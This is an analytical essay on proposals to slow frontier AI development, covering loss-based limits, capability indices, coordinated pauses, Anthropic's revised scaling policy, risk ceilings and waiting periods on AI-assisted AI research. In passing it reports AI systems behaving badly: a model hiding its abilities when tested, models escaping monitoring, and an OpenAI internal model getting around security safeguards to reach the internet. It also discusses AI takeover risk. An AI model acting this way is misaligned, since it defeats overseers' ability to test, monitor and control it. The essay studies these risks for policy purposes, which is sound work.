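Three OpenAI employees quickly replied that the adjustment was easy, and they were right. Davidmanheim still had a point that a company acting in good faith shouldn't leave its rivals to explain why its rule needs correcting. OpenAI's own curve may have the same problem, because GPT-4o splits text differently from GPT-4, and it is unclear whether the figures correct for this.

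Dividing by bytes does not help if the companies use different texts. Anthropic and OpenAI each measure loss on their own code, so outsiders can compare the slopes of the two curves but not their levels, as oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) points out. A common limit would need one set of texts for everyone, kept secret from the developers because training on a text makes a model's loss on it misleadingly low. Ivanov used texts written after the training data cutoffs of all the models he tested. He could run those models himself, but testing an unreleased model from OpenAI or Anthropic requires the company's cooperation.

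### Kaplan's reply

On 30 November, the newsletter Don't Worry About the Vase complained that Anthropic preferred tests of capability but had not named a concrete alternative to loss. Kaplan's reply four days later included Anthropic's own loss curve, from the first Claude model of 2023 to its three unreleased models. The newest of these, from November, has a much lower loss than its predecessors, and its general capability is well above that of Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest public model, according to 凤凰网.

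Kaplan's main objection is that pretraining loss leaves out reinforcement learning. He compares the loss of several OpenAI models with their scores on Anthropic's internal index of general capability. oaoage gives these figures:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

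A limit of 0.88 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. Similarly, though on a smaller scale, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet have almost the same loss but score 130, 133 and 140.

OpenAI's history strengthens the objection. Its models' loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, so a limit slightly below GPT-4's loss would have prevented very little of the progress in between. But pretraining has improved quickly since GPT-5.3, so a limit on loss would slow developers more now than it would have then.

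Ivanov estimated the size of the gap using 19 open-weight reasoning models (models trained to work through a problem in writing before answering) released between January 2025 and July 2026. He fitted a formula that predicts a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a public measure of general capability, from its loss per unit of text and its release date. Among models with the same loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 points for the best open-weight models overall. The first rate is 52% of the second, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% to 75%.

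If the result carries over to the leading companies, a cap on loss would at best cut the speed of progress roughly in half. Ivanov is not sure that it carries over, especially since companies under a cap would put more effort into methods the cap doesn't restrict. Even so, halving the pace would be a large effect for such a simple rule.

Kaplan's other two objections concern what companies would do once a limit was in force. One is that they could easily make the loss look worse. A model with a loss of 0.69 is inside Pachocki's window. If its developer halves the probability the model gives to the correct token in one position out of ten, the measured loss rises by 0.1 × ln 2, or 0.069, to about 0.76. In Ivanov's extreme example, a model that can never write the letter Z has an infinite loss but could still be extremely capable.

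Davidmanheim thinks loss is harder to manipulate than most measures, but concedes that a developer could easily and deliberately raise it for a particular text. An inspector with access to the model could probably catch crude tricks by training it briefly on similar text and checking whether the loss drops suspiciously fast, though subtle tricks would be harder to find.

The remaining objection is that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce models that behave in ways people don't intend. According to 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments, the simulated tasks on which models practise, and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. The objection is plausible, but it applies only if the rule limits loss alone. Pachocki's "other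 measurements" could also cover reinforcement learning.

Kaplan proposes tracking three quantities alongside loss: a model's general capability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Lorica (2026) likewise says in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that AI's share of AI research and progress in monitoring deserve at least as much attention as the usual measures of performance.

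A rule that uses several measures must specify how they combine. Suppose a developer must stop when a model's loss falls below 0.88 *or* its capability score exceeds 145. GPT-4.5 crosses the limit on loss and o3 crosses the limit on capability, so either model would trigger a stop. If a model had to cross both limits, none of the four OpenAI models in the table would have triggered one. The stricter "or" rule prevents developers from using reinforcement learning to get around the limits.

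Zach Stein-Perlman objected, in reply to Davidmanheim, that adding measures doesn't stop progress from building up while a company waits at the limit. He prefers compute caps and doubts that anyone will soon know how to show that resuming is safe.

### Capability indices and task length

The Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI, combines results from many benchmarks into one number, using the method of the *Rosetta Stone* paper by Ho and colleagues. It assumes that a model's score on a benchmark depends on the gap between the model's capability C and the benchmark's difficulty D:

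score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D))).

The number a describes how sharply the benchmark separates weaker models from stronger ones. If D is 140 and a is 0.1, a model with a capability of 140 scores 50%, one at 150 scores 73%, and one at 160 scores 88%. Epoch's program finds the values of C, D and a that best fit all the known results together. A model tested only on hard benchmarks can therefore be placed on the same scale as one tested only on easy ones.

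The ECI measures the finished model, so it includes the gains from reinforcement learning. According to Epoch AI, the best score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. But the scores are imprecise. Epoch's estimate for o3 is 147.06, with a 90% interval from 145.34 to 148.51, which spans almost three months of progress at the faster rate. The parties would therefore have to agree whether a limit applies to the estimate or to the top of the interval.

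Epoch AI requires at least four benchmark results for each model and warns that developers can optimize for particular benchmarks, which inflates their scores. Under a shared limit, developers would instead have an incentive to score too low. Models can also behave differently when tested.

According to the online guide *Epoch AI*, Anthropic's internal index is a version of the ECI built mostly on its own private benchmarks, and its scores are not directly comparable with Epoch's. A rule could not rely on an index that only one party can calculate. It would also have to specify a version of the index, because Epoch once rescaled its scores, moving GPT-5 from 2.7 to 150, and such a change would make any limit written in the old units meaningless.

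METR's time horizon is easier to understand. It is how long a skilled person takes to do the software tasks that a model completes half the time. A legislator would understand a limit of "one working week", but not a limit of 0.70 or 160. However, testers can't enforce a limit beyond their longest tasks, and a working week is well beyond the 13 hours that METR could measure in the summer. The measure is also sensitive to small changes in performance, since solving about six percentage points more of METR's tasks corresponds to a doubling of the time horizon.

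Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates a 90% acceleration in the ECI to April 2024 and a 40% acceleration in METR's time horizon to October 2024. The agreement between the two measures is weaker evidence of a speedup than it seems, because testers were adding many reasoning-heavy tasks at about the time that companies began training reasoning models. Both measures may have started to favor the new models' strengths.

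### Scales without equal units

None of the capability scales measures ability in equal steps, the way a thermometer measures temperature. The ECI's units depend on the curve assumed in its formula, and a different curve that fitted the results equally well would space the models differently. Loss has exact units, but they measure prediction error, and nobody knows whether a fall from 0.80 to 0.75 adds as much ability as a fall from 0.75 to 0.70.

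How large a gain in time horizon appears can depend heavily on the scale used. METR estimated time horizons of 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and 719 minutes for Claude Opus 4.6. The increase of 426 minutes is larger than all earlier AI gains combined, but it is also about 1.3 doublings, or five months of ordinary progress at one doubling every four months.

This is a serious problem for a rule that limits speed. If two companies agree to gain no more than 7 ECI points a year, that limit may allow a very different pace of real progress at a score of 150 than at 170. Ivanov's 52% has the same weakness because it treats every ECI point as equal.

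A fixed limit requires much less of its scale, which only has to rank models correctly by capability. Parties could even do without numbers and agree to build nothing stronger than a named model, as the 2023 open letter proposed with GPT-4. They would still have to decide what "stronger" means when measures rank models differently, as they do with o3 and GPT-4.5.

### Who would set the limit

A common limit also needs someone with the authority to choose the number and revise it. In October 2026, The Information's *Altman Describes Three Endgames for AI* reported that Altman had told OpenAI employees about three proposals for developing AI safely. They concern who would control AI and do not include a level of capability. 龙, in *Altman提出AI发展的三条“终局之路*, summarizes them:

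- An international body like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities, would enforce safety standards. Altman favors this. In 2023 he and two OpenAI colleagues suggested a similar body that could inspect systems, require audits and track the use of computing power and energy.
- The main AI companies would merge or pool their results in an institution like CERN, the European physics laboratory, and supply new models to the participating countries. Altman named this plan after Demis Hassabis, who had the idea about ten years ago.
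- The first company to achieve recursive self-improvement would use its new wealth to deprive every other developer of computing power. Altman named this plan after Yudkowsky, called it obviously bad, and said he included it only for completeness.

The international body best suits a common limit because it leaves the developers separate and holds them to the same standard. If the developers merged, they would still have to decide when to stop, but they would no longer need to bargain over it as rivals. The last plan would involve no agreement.

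Altman said that OpenAI would have to decide within a year which path to promote. He acknowledged that the international body and the merger both require large-scale coordination, and that for now OpenAI can't give up any advantage to its competitors. The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem* predicted the company would soon discover how hard it is to get every frontier developer to agree.

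OpenAI, Google and Anthropic are setting up a Standards Authority for Frontier AI, which they plan to open by early 2027. They disagree about whether it should test models' capabilities itself or leave that to outside organizations. They would need to settle this before applying a common limit, because OpenAI and Anthropic each measure loss on their own code.

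## Pauses triggered by safety tests

A conditional pause, unlike a common limit, does not delay developers while their models keep passing safety tests. Its drafters have to decide which test result triggers the pause, who must stop which activity, and what conditions allow work to resume.

Suppose five companies agree to halt training of their most capable models if any of their models can guide an untrained person through making a dangerous virus. If one company's model fails this test, the other four must also halt, even though their own models passed. All five may resume once an outside tester has tried 1,000 times to get such help from the failed model and succeeded fewer than five times.

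### The joint scheme of 2023

Alaga and Schuett (2023), in *Coordinated pausing*, set out the joint form in five steps:

1. Developers or outside testers check frontier models for dangerous capabilities, such as finding security flaws or helping to develop biological weapons.
2. When a model fails, its developer stops training it, stops developing and releasing similar models, and publishes no related research.
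3. The other developers learn of the failure and do the same with their own similar models.
4. The developer isolates the model, investigates why it failed and adds safeguards.
5. Developers resume once they reach a safety threshold, which may be stricter than the one the model failed.

The pause would also affect products already on sale, because developers would restrict access to similar models they had released. Nobody can recall a model that people have downloaded, so participants would have to stop offering frontier models for download.

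The scheme has four versions, which differ mainly in who is in charge:

| Version | Who runs the tests | Who makes developers pause | Who decides when they resume |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Developers, outside testers or both | Nobody, apart from public pressure and whistleblowers | Each developer |
| Pausing agreement | An auditor | The other developers, through penalties in a contract | The developers together |
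| Mutual auditor | One auditor that all the developers hire | The auditor | The auditor |
| Legal requirement | An auditor | A regulator | The regulator |

Alaga and Schuett like voluntary pausing least, and think a mutual auditor comes closest to being both useful and achievable. A single auditor would apply the same tests and thresholds to every developer. It could also pass on news of a failure without rivals having to talk to each other, which might ease antitrust problems. Alaga and Schuett doubt that developers would sign a binding contract, and point out that a company could break one and pay the penalty. They eventually want the law to require pauses, because only that option gives an elected government a say, but they expect legislation to be slow.

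Alaga and Schuett cite a survey of 51 experts in which 93% thought developers should pause if they detected sufficiently dangerous capabilities. Yet by late 2026, the leading developers had not signed a joint agreement to pause. Companies had instead promised individually to pause if their own models became too dangerous.

### Promises that companies made alone

Anthropic published the first of these promises in September 2023, the same month as Alaga and Schuett's paper. Under its Responsible Scaling Policy, if a model reached a certain capability level, such as being able to help people make biological weapons, Anthropic had to have matching safeguards or pause until they were ready. An early defense of such policies, *RSPs are pauses done right*, argued that companies and governments could act on specific commitments but didn't know how to respond to vague calls for a pause.

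In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They included Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and the Chinese developer Zhipu. Each promised to publish a safety framework that set thresholds above which it would consider risks intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if it couldn't keep the risks below those thresholds.

Each company chose its own thresholds and judged its own models, so these promises only resembled a joint conditional pause. If OpenAI's model failed, Google had no duty to stop. The 16 signatories made separate promises on the same day, and any company could set its threshold so high that its promise would never take effect.

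### Why Anthropic dropped its promise

Anthropic's promise to pause always had an exception. The original policy let the company loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* (Williams and Freund, 2026). The second version, from October 2024, also let it lower its safeguards if a rival was about to reach a dangerous level of capability without equivalent safeguards. On 24 February 2026, the company removed the general promise to pause and kept only narrower promises that depend on its competitors.

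Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) attributes the change to a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. One executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as quoted in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

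In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) also gave more practical reasons. It had hoped that models would cross clear thresholds, which would help it persuade governments and other companies to act. Instead they entered a "zone of ambiguity". They passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so Anthropic could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests didn't prove that it was high. An extensive laboratory trial was also inconclusive, and stronger models were available by the time such studies finished. Meanwhile, the US government had turned towards competitiveness and growth. Some safeguards planned for later models, such as protection against the most capable state hackers, were probably beyond any single company.

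Karnofsky, who led the rewriting of Anthropic's policy, says in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that he felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that models lacked the relevant capabilities, because admitting that they had them could have forced a very damaging pause. He doesn't think the company actually made unreasonable calls. He also says the situation isn't a prisoner's dilemma, because he believes some companies close behind the frontier would treat a rival's pause as an opportunity.

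That last argument is weak because taking advantage of a rival's restraint is what players do in a prisoner's dilemma. The comparison fails only if those companies would refuse to slow down even under a deal that bound everyone, and Karnofsky declines to name them.

Anthropic still promises to delay development in two situations. Both concern "highly capable" models, which for now means models that could compress two years of the AI progress of 2018–2024 into one:

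- If Anthropic has a clear lead, it will delay until it can argue strongly that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, or until it no longer has a significant lead.
- If all competitors at that level can make such an argument, it will delay until its own safety measures are at least as good as theirs.

A single competitor without adequate safeguards is enough to release Anthropic from its promise to match the others. If there are four competitors, each with an independent 80% chance of having adequate safeguards, the chance that all four do is 0.8^4, or about 41%. Anthropic also decides for itself whether its competitors' safeguards are adequate.

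### What the critics said

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), Zvi credits Anthropic with admitting the change in advance, which he considers much better than quietly breaking the promise later. But he thinks the company broke promises people had relied on, and that this makes it harder for labs and governments to cooperate in the future.

Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the company had bound itself to the policy. In the comments on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he argues that a company has not committed to pausing if it can change the commitment at any time. He cites old remarks by Evan Hubinger of Anthropic. Hubinger replies that he had said only that the policy made clear when the company would pause, and that whether the company might later revise the policy was a separate question. Karnofsky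 says he had always expected large revisions and has seen few specifics about who promised what.

Habryka's argument is stronger. A policy that a company can revise alone is useful for showing outsiders what the company currently intends, but it gives them little to rely on. By 26 May Anthropic had revised the policy three more times.

Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to accept it. They had already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and they prefer an honest policy to a promise the company would not keep. They also value its new reports on the risks of its models, including models it uses only internally. Eleven other companies have published frameworks like Anthropic's, and Williams and Freund worry that some will copy the weaker commitments without the extra openness.

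The old promise did affect Anthropic's behavior while the burden was bearable. Karnofsky credits it with better protection against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safeguards. Anthropic broke the promise when the next stage threatened to stop development, before any test result had forced a pause. One company's history can't prove that every such promise will fail, but the incentive to break one is clear. In a self-enforcing agreement, a party keeps its word because the others would otherwise stop cooperating. Anthropic lost some trust by breaking its promise, but it had no cooperation to lose because its rivals were already racing.

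Within months Anthropic was asking for something closer to the joint form. In June it called for a way for developers to slow down or temporarily pause together if the risks became significant, according to the Dallas Sun's *AI firm urges coordinated slowdown if risks become too high* (2026). The same month, Amodei wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that Anthropic's proposed compulsory tests would cover hacking, biological weapons, loss of control over AI, and automated research that could worsen the other three dangers. This testing plan resembles the legal version of coordinated pausing, but the government could only block or reverse a model's release. The developer could continue training the model, and its rivals would not have to stop.

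### False alarms

A joint pause multiplies the effect of mistakes. Suppose five developers each test their models four times a year, a safe model has a 2% chance of failing any test, and all five must stop if one model fails. They run 20 tests a year between them. If all the models are safe and the results are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is

1 − 0.98^20 ≈ 33%.

A developer that stopped only for its own failures would have a 1 − 0.98^4, or about 8%, chance of being stopped by a false alarm in a given year. Most of the false alarms that stop a company under the joint rule therefore come from its rivals' models. The five developers together average 0.4 false alarms a year, so if each causes a three-month pause, each developer loses about five weeks a year on average.

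The rules could require developers to repeat a failed test and pause only if the model fails again. A safe model would fail both tests 0.04% of the time, which cuts the yearly chance of a false pause to 0.8%. But a dangerous model would also get a second chance to pass. If one test catches 90% of dangerous models, requiring two failures catches only 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%, so the share that goes undetected rises from 10% to 19%.

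Running three tests and pausing after any two failures would be more accurate but would cost more. The last column of the table assumes that one in 100 models tested is dangerous.

| What triggers the pause | Chance of a false pause in a year if all models are safe | Dangerous models missed | Pauses caused by a dangerous model |
|---|---|---|---|
| One failed test | 33% | 10% | 31% |
| A failed test and a failed retest | 0.8% | 19% | 95% |
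| Two failures in three tests | 2.3% | 2.8% | 89% |

With a single test, more than two-thirds of pauses would be mistakes. Alaga and Schuett worry that people who have heard unjustified warnings may ignore a justified one ("wolf cries"). They want a very high threshold for pausing because pauses are so intrusive, but they also want to avoid missing dangerous models, and they don't settle how to balance the two.

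The table probably overstates the benefit of repeated testing. If half of all false alarms recur because the same quirk of the model causes the same error, requiring a retest lowers the yearly chance of a false pause only to 18%. A dangerous model that recognizes tests and hides its abilities might pass all three. A second test is therefore much more useful if it uses a different method.

The parties also need a rule for the time between the failure and the retest. They could stop training immediately and resume if the model passes. If a retest takes two weeks, false alarms would delay each developer by less than a week a year on average, apart from the rare long pause after a second false alarm. Nobody would continue training a dangerous model during those two weeks. This seems a good compromise for the early part of a pause, though it doesn't catch dangerous models that pass the retest.

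### Who judges the result

The arithmetic treats every result as a pass or a fail, but the results of Anthropic's biology tests were often neither. Someone has to interpret such results, and a developer judging its own model faces the pressure Karnofsky describes.

A joint rule also tempts developers to seek a pause for competitive advantage. Alaga and Schuett warn that a leading developer might dishonestly trigger one to delay its competitors, and that a developer that is behind might want one to catch up. If the developers decided by vote, their positions in the race would probably influence them as much as the evidence.

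An auditor has less reason to favor one side, but companies may resist giving one organization that much power. A mistaken judgment could cost them billions of dollars, so they would want tests that leave little room for opinion. But developers can train models to pass fixed tests without making the models safer. Amodei says that, under voluntary policies like Anthropic's, rigid lists of requirements can make companies spend 95% of their effort on things that turn out to matter very little, while they miss some of the largest risks.

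Alaga and Schuett suggest keeping some test questions and methods secret, and involving people at several stages, so that developers can't practise against the whole test. The parties could agree in advance on which dangers count and how strong the evidence must be, and leave the auditor free to change the questions. The auditor would still need some discretion, particularly over when development can resume. Developers whose models never failed will want to resume before the developer of the dangerous model does, and they will have a fair argument if nobody has found the same problem in their models.

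### Why one failure should stop the others

The best reason for pausing all companies is that similar models are likely to have similar capabilities. If one company's model can design a dangerous virus, a rival's model of similar strength may be able to too, even if it has passed a test that misses 10% of dangerous models. Without a joint pause, the rival could go on to build a stronger version.

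A joint pause also gives companies less reason to dismiss dangerous test results. Suppose a company with a three-month lead finds a danger that will take four months to fix. If it must pause alone, it ends up a month behind and has a strong reason to explain the result away, whereas it keeps its lead if everyone pauses. Alaga and Schuett add that developers would have an incentive to share safety methods, since a rival's failed safety test would make them pause too.

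The case for a joint pause is weaker when the cause of the failure is specific to one company. If one model learns to cheat because its training tasks were faulty, models trained on other tasks may not have the same problem. Alaga and Schuett would therefore stop work only on "similar" models. They mention architecture, size, training data and compute as possible measures of similarity, but leave the choice open. Companies keep much of this information secret from each other, so they would need an auditor to compare their models.

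Under a less disruptive rule, the other developers would quickly run the test that the first model failed, and pause only if their own models failed it too. They would lose much less time to false alarms. But the company that reported the danger would often have to pause alone, so it would again have a reason to hide the result.

### A ceiling on assessed risk

Tests for specific capabilities can miss dangers nobody thought to test for. The AI Futures Project would ideally have governments limit the overall chance of catastrophe. Outside assessors with employee-level access would estimate the risk each company's activities would create over a coming period, and a weighted average of their estimates would have to stay below a ceiling. The group's example is a 1% chance of existential catastrophe per company per month. A company above the ceiling could pause a training run, withdraw a model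 or add safeguards. Companies could also agree on a ceiling among themselves.

The 1% comes from rough guesses about the period between AI that fully automates coding and AI that outperforms top experts at virtually all mental work. In the group's example, this takes 18 months at full speed, with a 75% chance of an irreversible AI takeover. Good regulation might reduce the chance to about 40% while keeping the United States ahead of China. Three companies working for 18 months make 54 company-months, so if each creates the same risk r every month, then

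1 − (1 − r)^54 = 0.40,

which gives r ≈ 0.94%, or roughly 1%. A 75% total would correspond to about 2.5% a month.

A monthly ceiling does not limit the total risk, though. If regulation stretched the same period to 30 months and all three companies stayed at 1% a month, the chance of catastrophe would be 1 − 0.99^90, or about 60%. It would be the same with five companies working for 18 months. To stay at 40%, the parties would need a risk budget for the whole period, and would have to divide it again whenever another company reached the frontier.

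The AI Futures Project admits that a 1% risk is enormously high. American aviation rules allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour for each aircraft. Spread evenly over a month, a 1% risk is almost 14,000 times that hourly limit, and the catastrophe would be far worse than a plane crash. The group still expects that even 1% might be extremely difficult to achieve.

A risk ceiling has an advantage over a cap on compute because it rewards companies for becoming safer as well as for slowing down. A company could stay below the ceiling by choosing a less efficient design whose reasoning people can follow, or by withdrawing a model that tried to deceive its developers. A company with a strong enough safety case could advance quickly.

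It is much more doubtful that anyone can estimate the risk well enough. Suppose three assessors with equal weights put a company's monthly risk at 0.2%, 0.8% and 3%. The average is 1.33%, so the company must change its plans. If the most worried assessor had said 1.9%, the average would be 0.97% and the company could continue. One assessor's opinion would decide whether a multibillion-dollar project went ahead, and the company would know which assessor to persuade.

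The assessors could not learn much from their record either. If the true risk were 1% per company per month, three companies would have a 58% chance of avoiding a catastrophe for 18 months. If it were 0.1%, the chance would be 95%. Eighteen months without a catastrophe would therefore be only weak evidence about which assessor was right. Smaller incidents, such as models escaping their monitoring, would provide more data, but assessors would still disagree about how often such incidents lead to something worse.

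The AI Futures Project acknowledges several of these difficulties. Companies would press assessors for low risk estimates, and a government could use a subjective standard to punish a company it disliked. The group has not settled on a definition of an irreversible takeover. The marker could be as early as a chief executive losing the ability to switch off the company's data center or as late as the deaths of more than a billion people, though by the later point governments might long since have lost the power to intervene. An existing outside assessment by METR gives no numerical estimate of risk.

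Anthropic's experience with biology is further reason for doubt. More than nine months after it introduced stronger safeguards in May 2025, and after paying for a large trial, it still lacked compelling evidence on whether its models' help with biological weapons posed a high risk. A ceiling would require assessors to estimate that danger, and every other one, for a future month. Their estimates could help a regulator compare two plans from the same company, but a rule that stops work at 1.0% and allows it at 0.9% requires far more precision than anyone has shown.

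## Waiting periods and other limits on using AI to build AI

An inspector can check compliance with a waiting period without the estimates that a risk ceiling depends on. The inspector only needs to know when the developer finished a model and what the developer has done with it since.

A waiting period targets recursive self-improvement, the feedback loop in which each model helps its developer finish the next one sooner. It delays when a developer can use each new model to speed up research but, unlike a compute ceiling or a common limit, does not restrict which models the developer may build.

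### How strong the loop is

The most direct evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

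The published evidence is mainly Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other analyses of the data give ratios from 1.1, which would mean hardly any acceleration, to 2.9. Including other developers' models gives 1.4. METR also relied on stronger evidence that Anthropic did not let it publish.

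METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. It is confident that faster growth in training compute is not the cause, though Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. If Anthropic's pace has doubled and AI is responsible for 80% of the increase, taking AI out of the research would slow progress by 40%, to 1.2 times the old pace. If Tadepalli is right that AI's share is below half, it would slow progress by less than 25%.

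People still do the most important work in building AI. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the central parts of model training by itself, though Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life". In another METR test, models designed new AI evaluations, but METR's employees considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). If AI remains poor at choosing what to study, human judgment will limit how quickly AI can help build better AI. But METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

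Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for "dramatic acceleration". The company reaches it when progress is twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks the company already has. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that its July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but says the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the review.

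Cotra adds that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Whether it will compound is far from clear, given how uncertain the starting figure is. Still, some well-informed people had underestimated the speedup. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) notes that Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

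### What Amodei proposed for everyone

On 30 November, Amodei outlined five principles for a law on frontier AI in his second essay:

1. **Risk assessment.** Companies assess the risks whenever they start training a new frontier model or using it internally, and disclose serious incidents.
2. **Testing and auditing.** Government agencies, or outside organizations they license, test frontier models.
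3. **Embedded evaluators.** Every frontier company has to admit them.
4. **A speed limit on recursive self-improvement.** Companies wait before using a new model to improve later ones.
5. **Pacing the frontier.** The law also slows the advance of frontier AI more generally.

He also wants the government to be able to block the release, training or internal use of a model that poses an unacceptable risk.

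The speed limit is meant to prevent what Amodei calls full recursive self-improvement, in which models build their successors without any human intervention or understanding. He thinks AI can't do this yet but may be able to soon. At the other extreme, companies have for years used AI for dull jobs such as writing code to filter data. He would use a waiting period to draw a line between the two.

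He suggests starting with a wait of 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could lengthen substantially. During that time, nobody could use a frontier model with "significantly greater capabilities" to make future frontier models more capable. The drafters would have to define "significantly", because a company that improved its model in many small steps, none of them significant, might never have to wait.

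### What Anthropic promised to do alone

Anthropic's own 14-day wait is much shorter. It covers only "research aimed at improving the capabilities of future AI models", in the wording Häggström quotes. During the wait, Anthropic can still use the new model for safety research and security, and can keep using older models for everything. The rule is attractive partly because safety researchers could have the best model to themselves during that time.

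The word "aimed" is a weakness, because research intended to make models safer can also make them more capable. Starting the waiting period when training ends is another weakness, because developers save intermediate versions of a model, called checkpoints, and a late one may be almost as capable as the finished model.

annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, has a design that deals with both problems. The developer sends an auditor a hash, a short fingerprint of a checkpoint's exact contents, and the clock starts then. Until the wait is over, the developer may use that checkpoint only for safety testing. A family of models comes under the rule as soon as any of its checkpoints is substantially more capable than the last model to complete its wait. In an emergency, the auditor could release one checkpoint early to deal with a specific incident,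 such as a harmful model already causing damage.

| Rule | Length of wait | Models covered | What the developer may not do meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei's proposed law | 60–90 days at first | Frontier models with significantly greater capabilities | Use the model to make future frontier models more capable |
| Anthropic's promise | 14 days | Each model that advances the frontier | Use it for research aimed at making future models more capable |
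| annawang's design | 10 days, possibly rising to 90 | Model families substantially more capable than the last to complete a wait | Use the checkpoint internally for anything except safety testing |

None of these rules stops the developer from training the next model. annawang considered banning this but decided against it because developers would submit fewer checkpoints for testing and save up better methods to use all at once later.

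Anthropic separately delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and will extend the delay if safety and security are not good enough by then. Amodei said that no incident or suspected incident had prompted the decision. He also said the delay had let Anthropic move staff to security and monitoring, and find and fix more than 18,000 security issues, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

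OpenAI had delayed training its most powerful models in September, after an internal model got around security safeguards and gained unauthorized access to the internet. Neither this delay nor Anthropic's was part of an agreement. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reports that both companies acknowledge the competitive disadvantage of slowing down.

### How much a wait slows development

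Suppose each generation of models takes 90 days of work, so a developer completes about 4.1 generations a year. If nothing else happens during the wait, a 14-day wait lengthens each generation to 104 days and reduces the rate to 3.5 a year. A 75-day wait, in the middle of Amodei's range, lengthens each generation to 165 days and reduces the rate to 2.2 a year.

In practice, plenty would happen. The researchers would keep working, with the previous model to help them. If they work at a fraction f of the speed the new model would allow, a wait of w days makes each generation last

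90 + (1 − f) × w days.

A pilot experiment in METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) gives a rough idea of f. Participants had eight hours to speed up a program that trains an existing model further, using either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, so they worked about 1.8 times as fast. By this measure, a team restricted to the older model works at about 56% of full speed.

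| Speed of work during the wait | Generations a year with a 14-day wait | Generations a year with a 75-day wait |
|---|---|---|
| No work at all | 3.5 | 2.2 |
| 56% of full speed | 3.8 | 3.0 |
| Full speed | 4.1 | 4.1 |

The middle row may still overstate the delay. METR tested only one task, and a training run that needs three weeks on a company's chips will take that long whichever model the researchers have. The bottom row describes a company that fills the entire wait with work that doesn't need the new model, so the rule would have no effect on it.

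The table also assumes that every generation takes equally long. A waiting period slows development more when generations are getting shorter. Suppose the next model takes 180 days of work and each new model doubles the speed of research, so that the following four take 90, 45, 22.5 and 11.25 days. The developer must wait after every model, including the one it has just finished. During each wait it uses the previous model, so it works at half the speed the new one would allow.

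| Wait | Fifth new model finished, if no work happens during waits | Fifth new model finished, if older models fill the waits |
|---|---|---|
| None | Day 349 | Day 349 |
| 14 days | Day 419 | Day 384 |
| 75 days | Day 724 | Day 510 |

If the developer uses older models for research during the 75-day waits, the first generation takes 218 days instead of 180, about 21% longer. The fifth takes 38 days instead of 11, more than three times as long. The developer finishes its fourth model before it may use the third for research. The wait therefore slows the loop most when the loop is running fastest, which is when evaluators would most need the time.

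A more detailed model gives results of about the same size. Eli Lifland's *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (AI Futures Project, 2026) estimates how long each measure would delay two milestones. The first two rows show the effect of a wait applied throughout the period of rapid progress.

| Measure | Delay to AI that fully automates AI research | Delay to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work |
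|---|---|---|
| A wait of 60–90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5–5 months |
| A wait of 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| Anthropic's six-week delay to one pretraining run | 2–3 days | 2–3 days |

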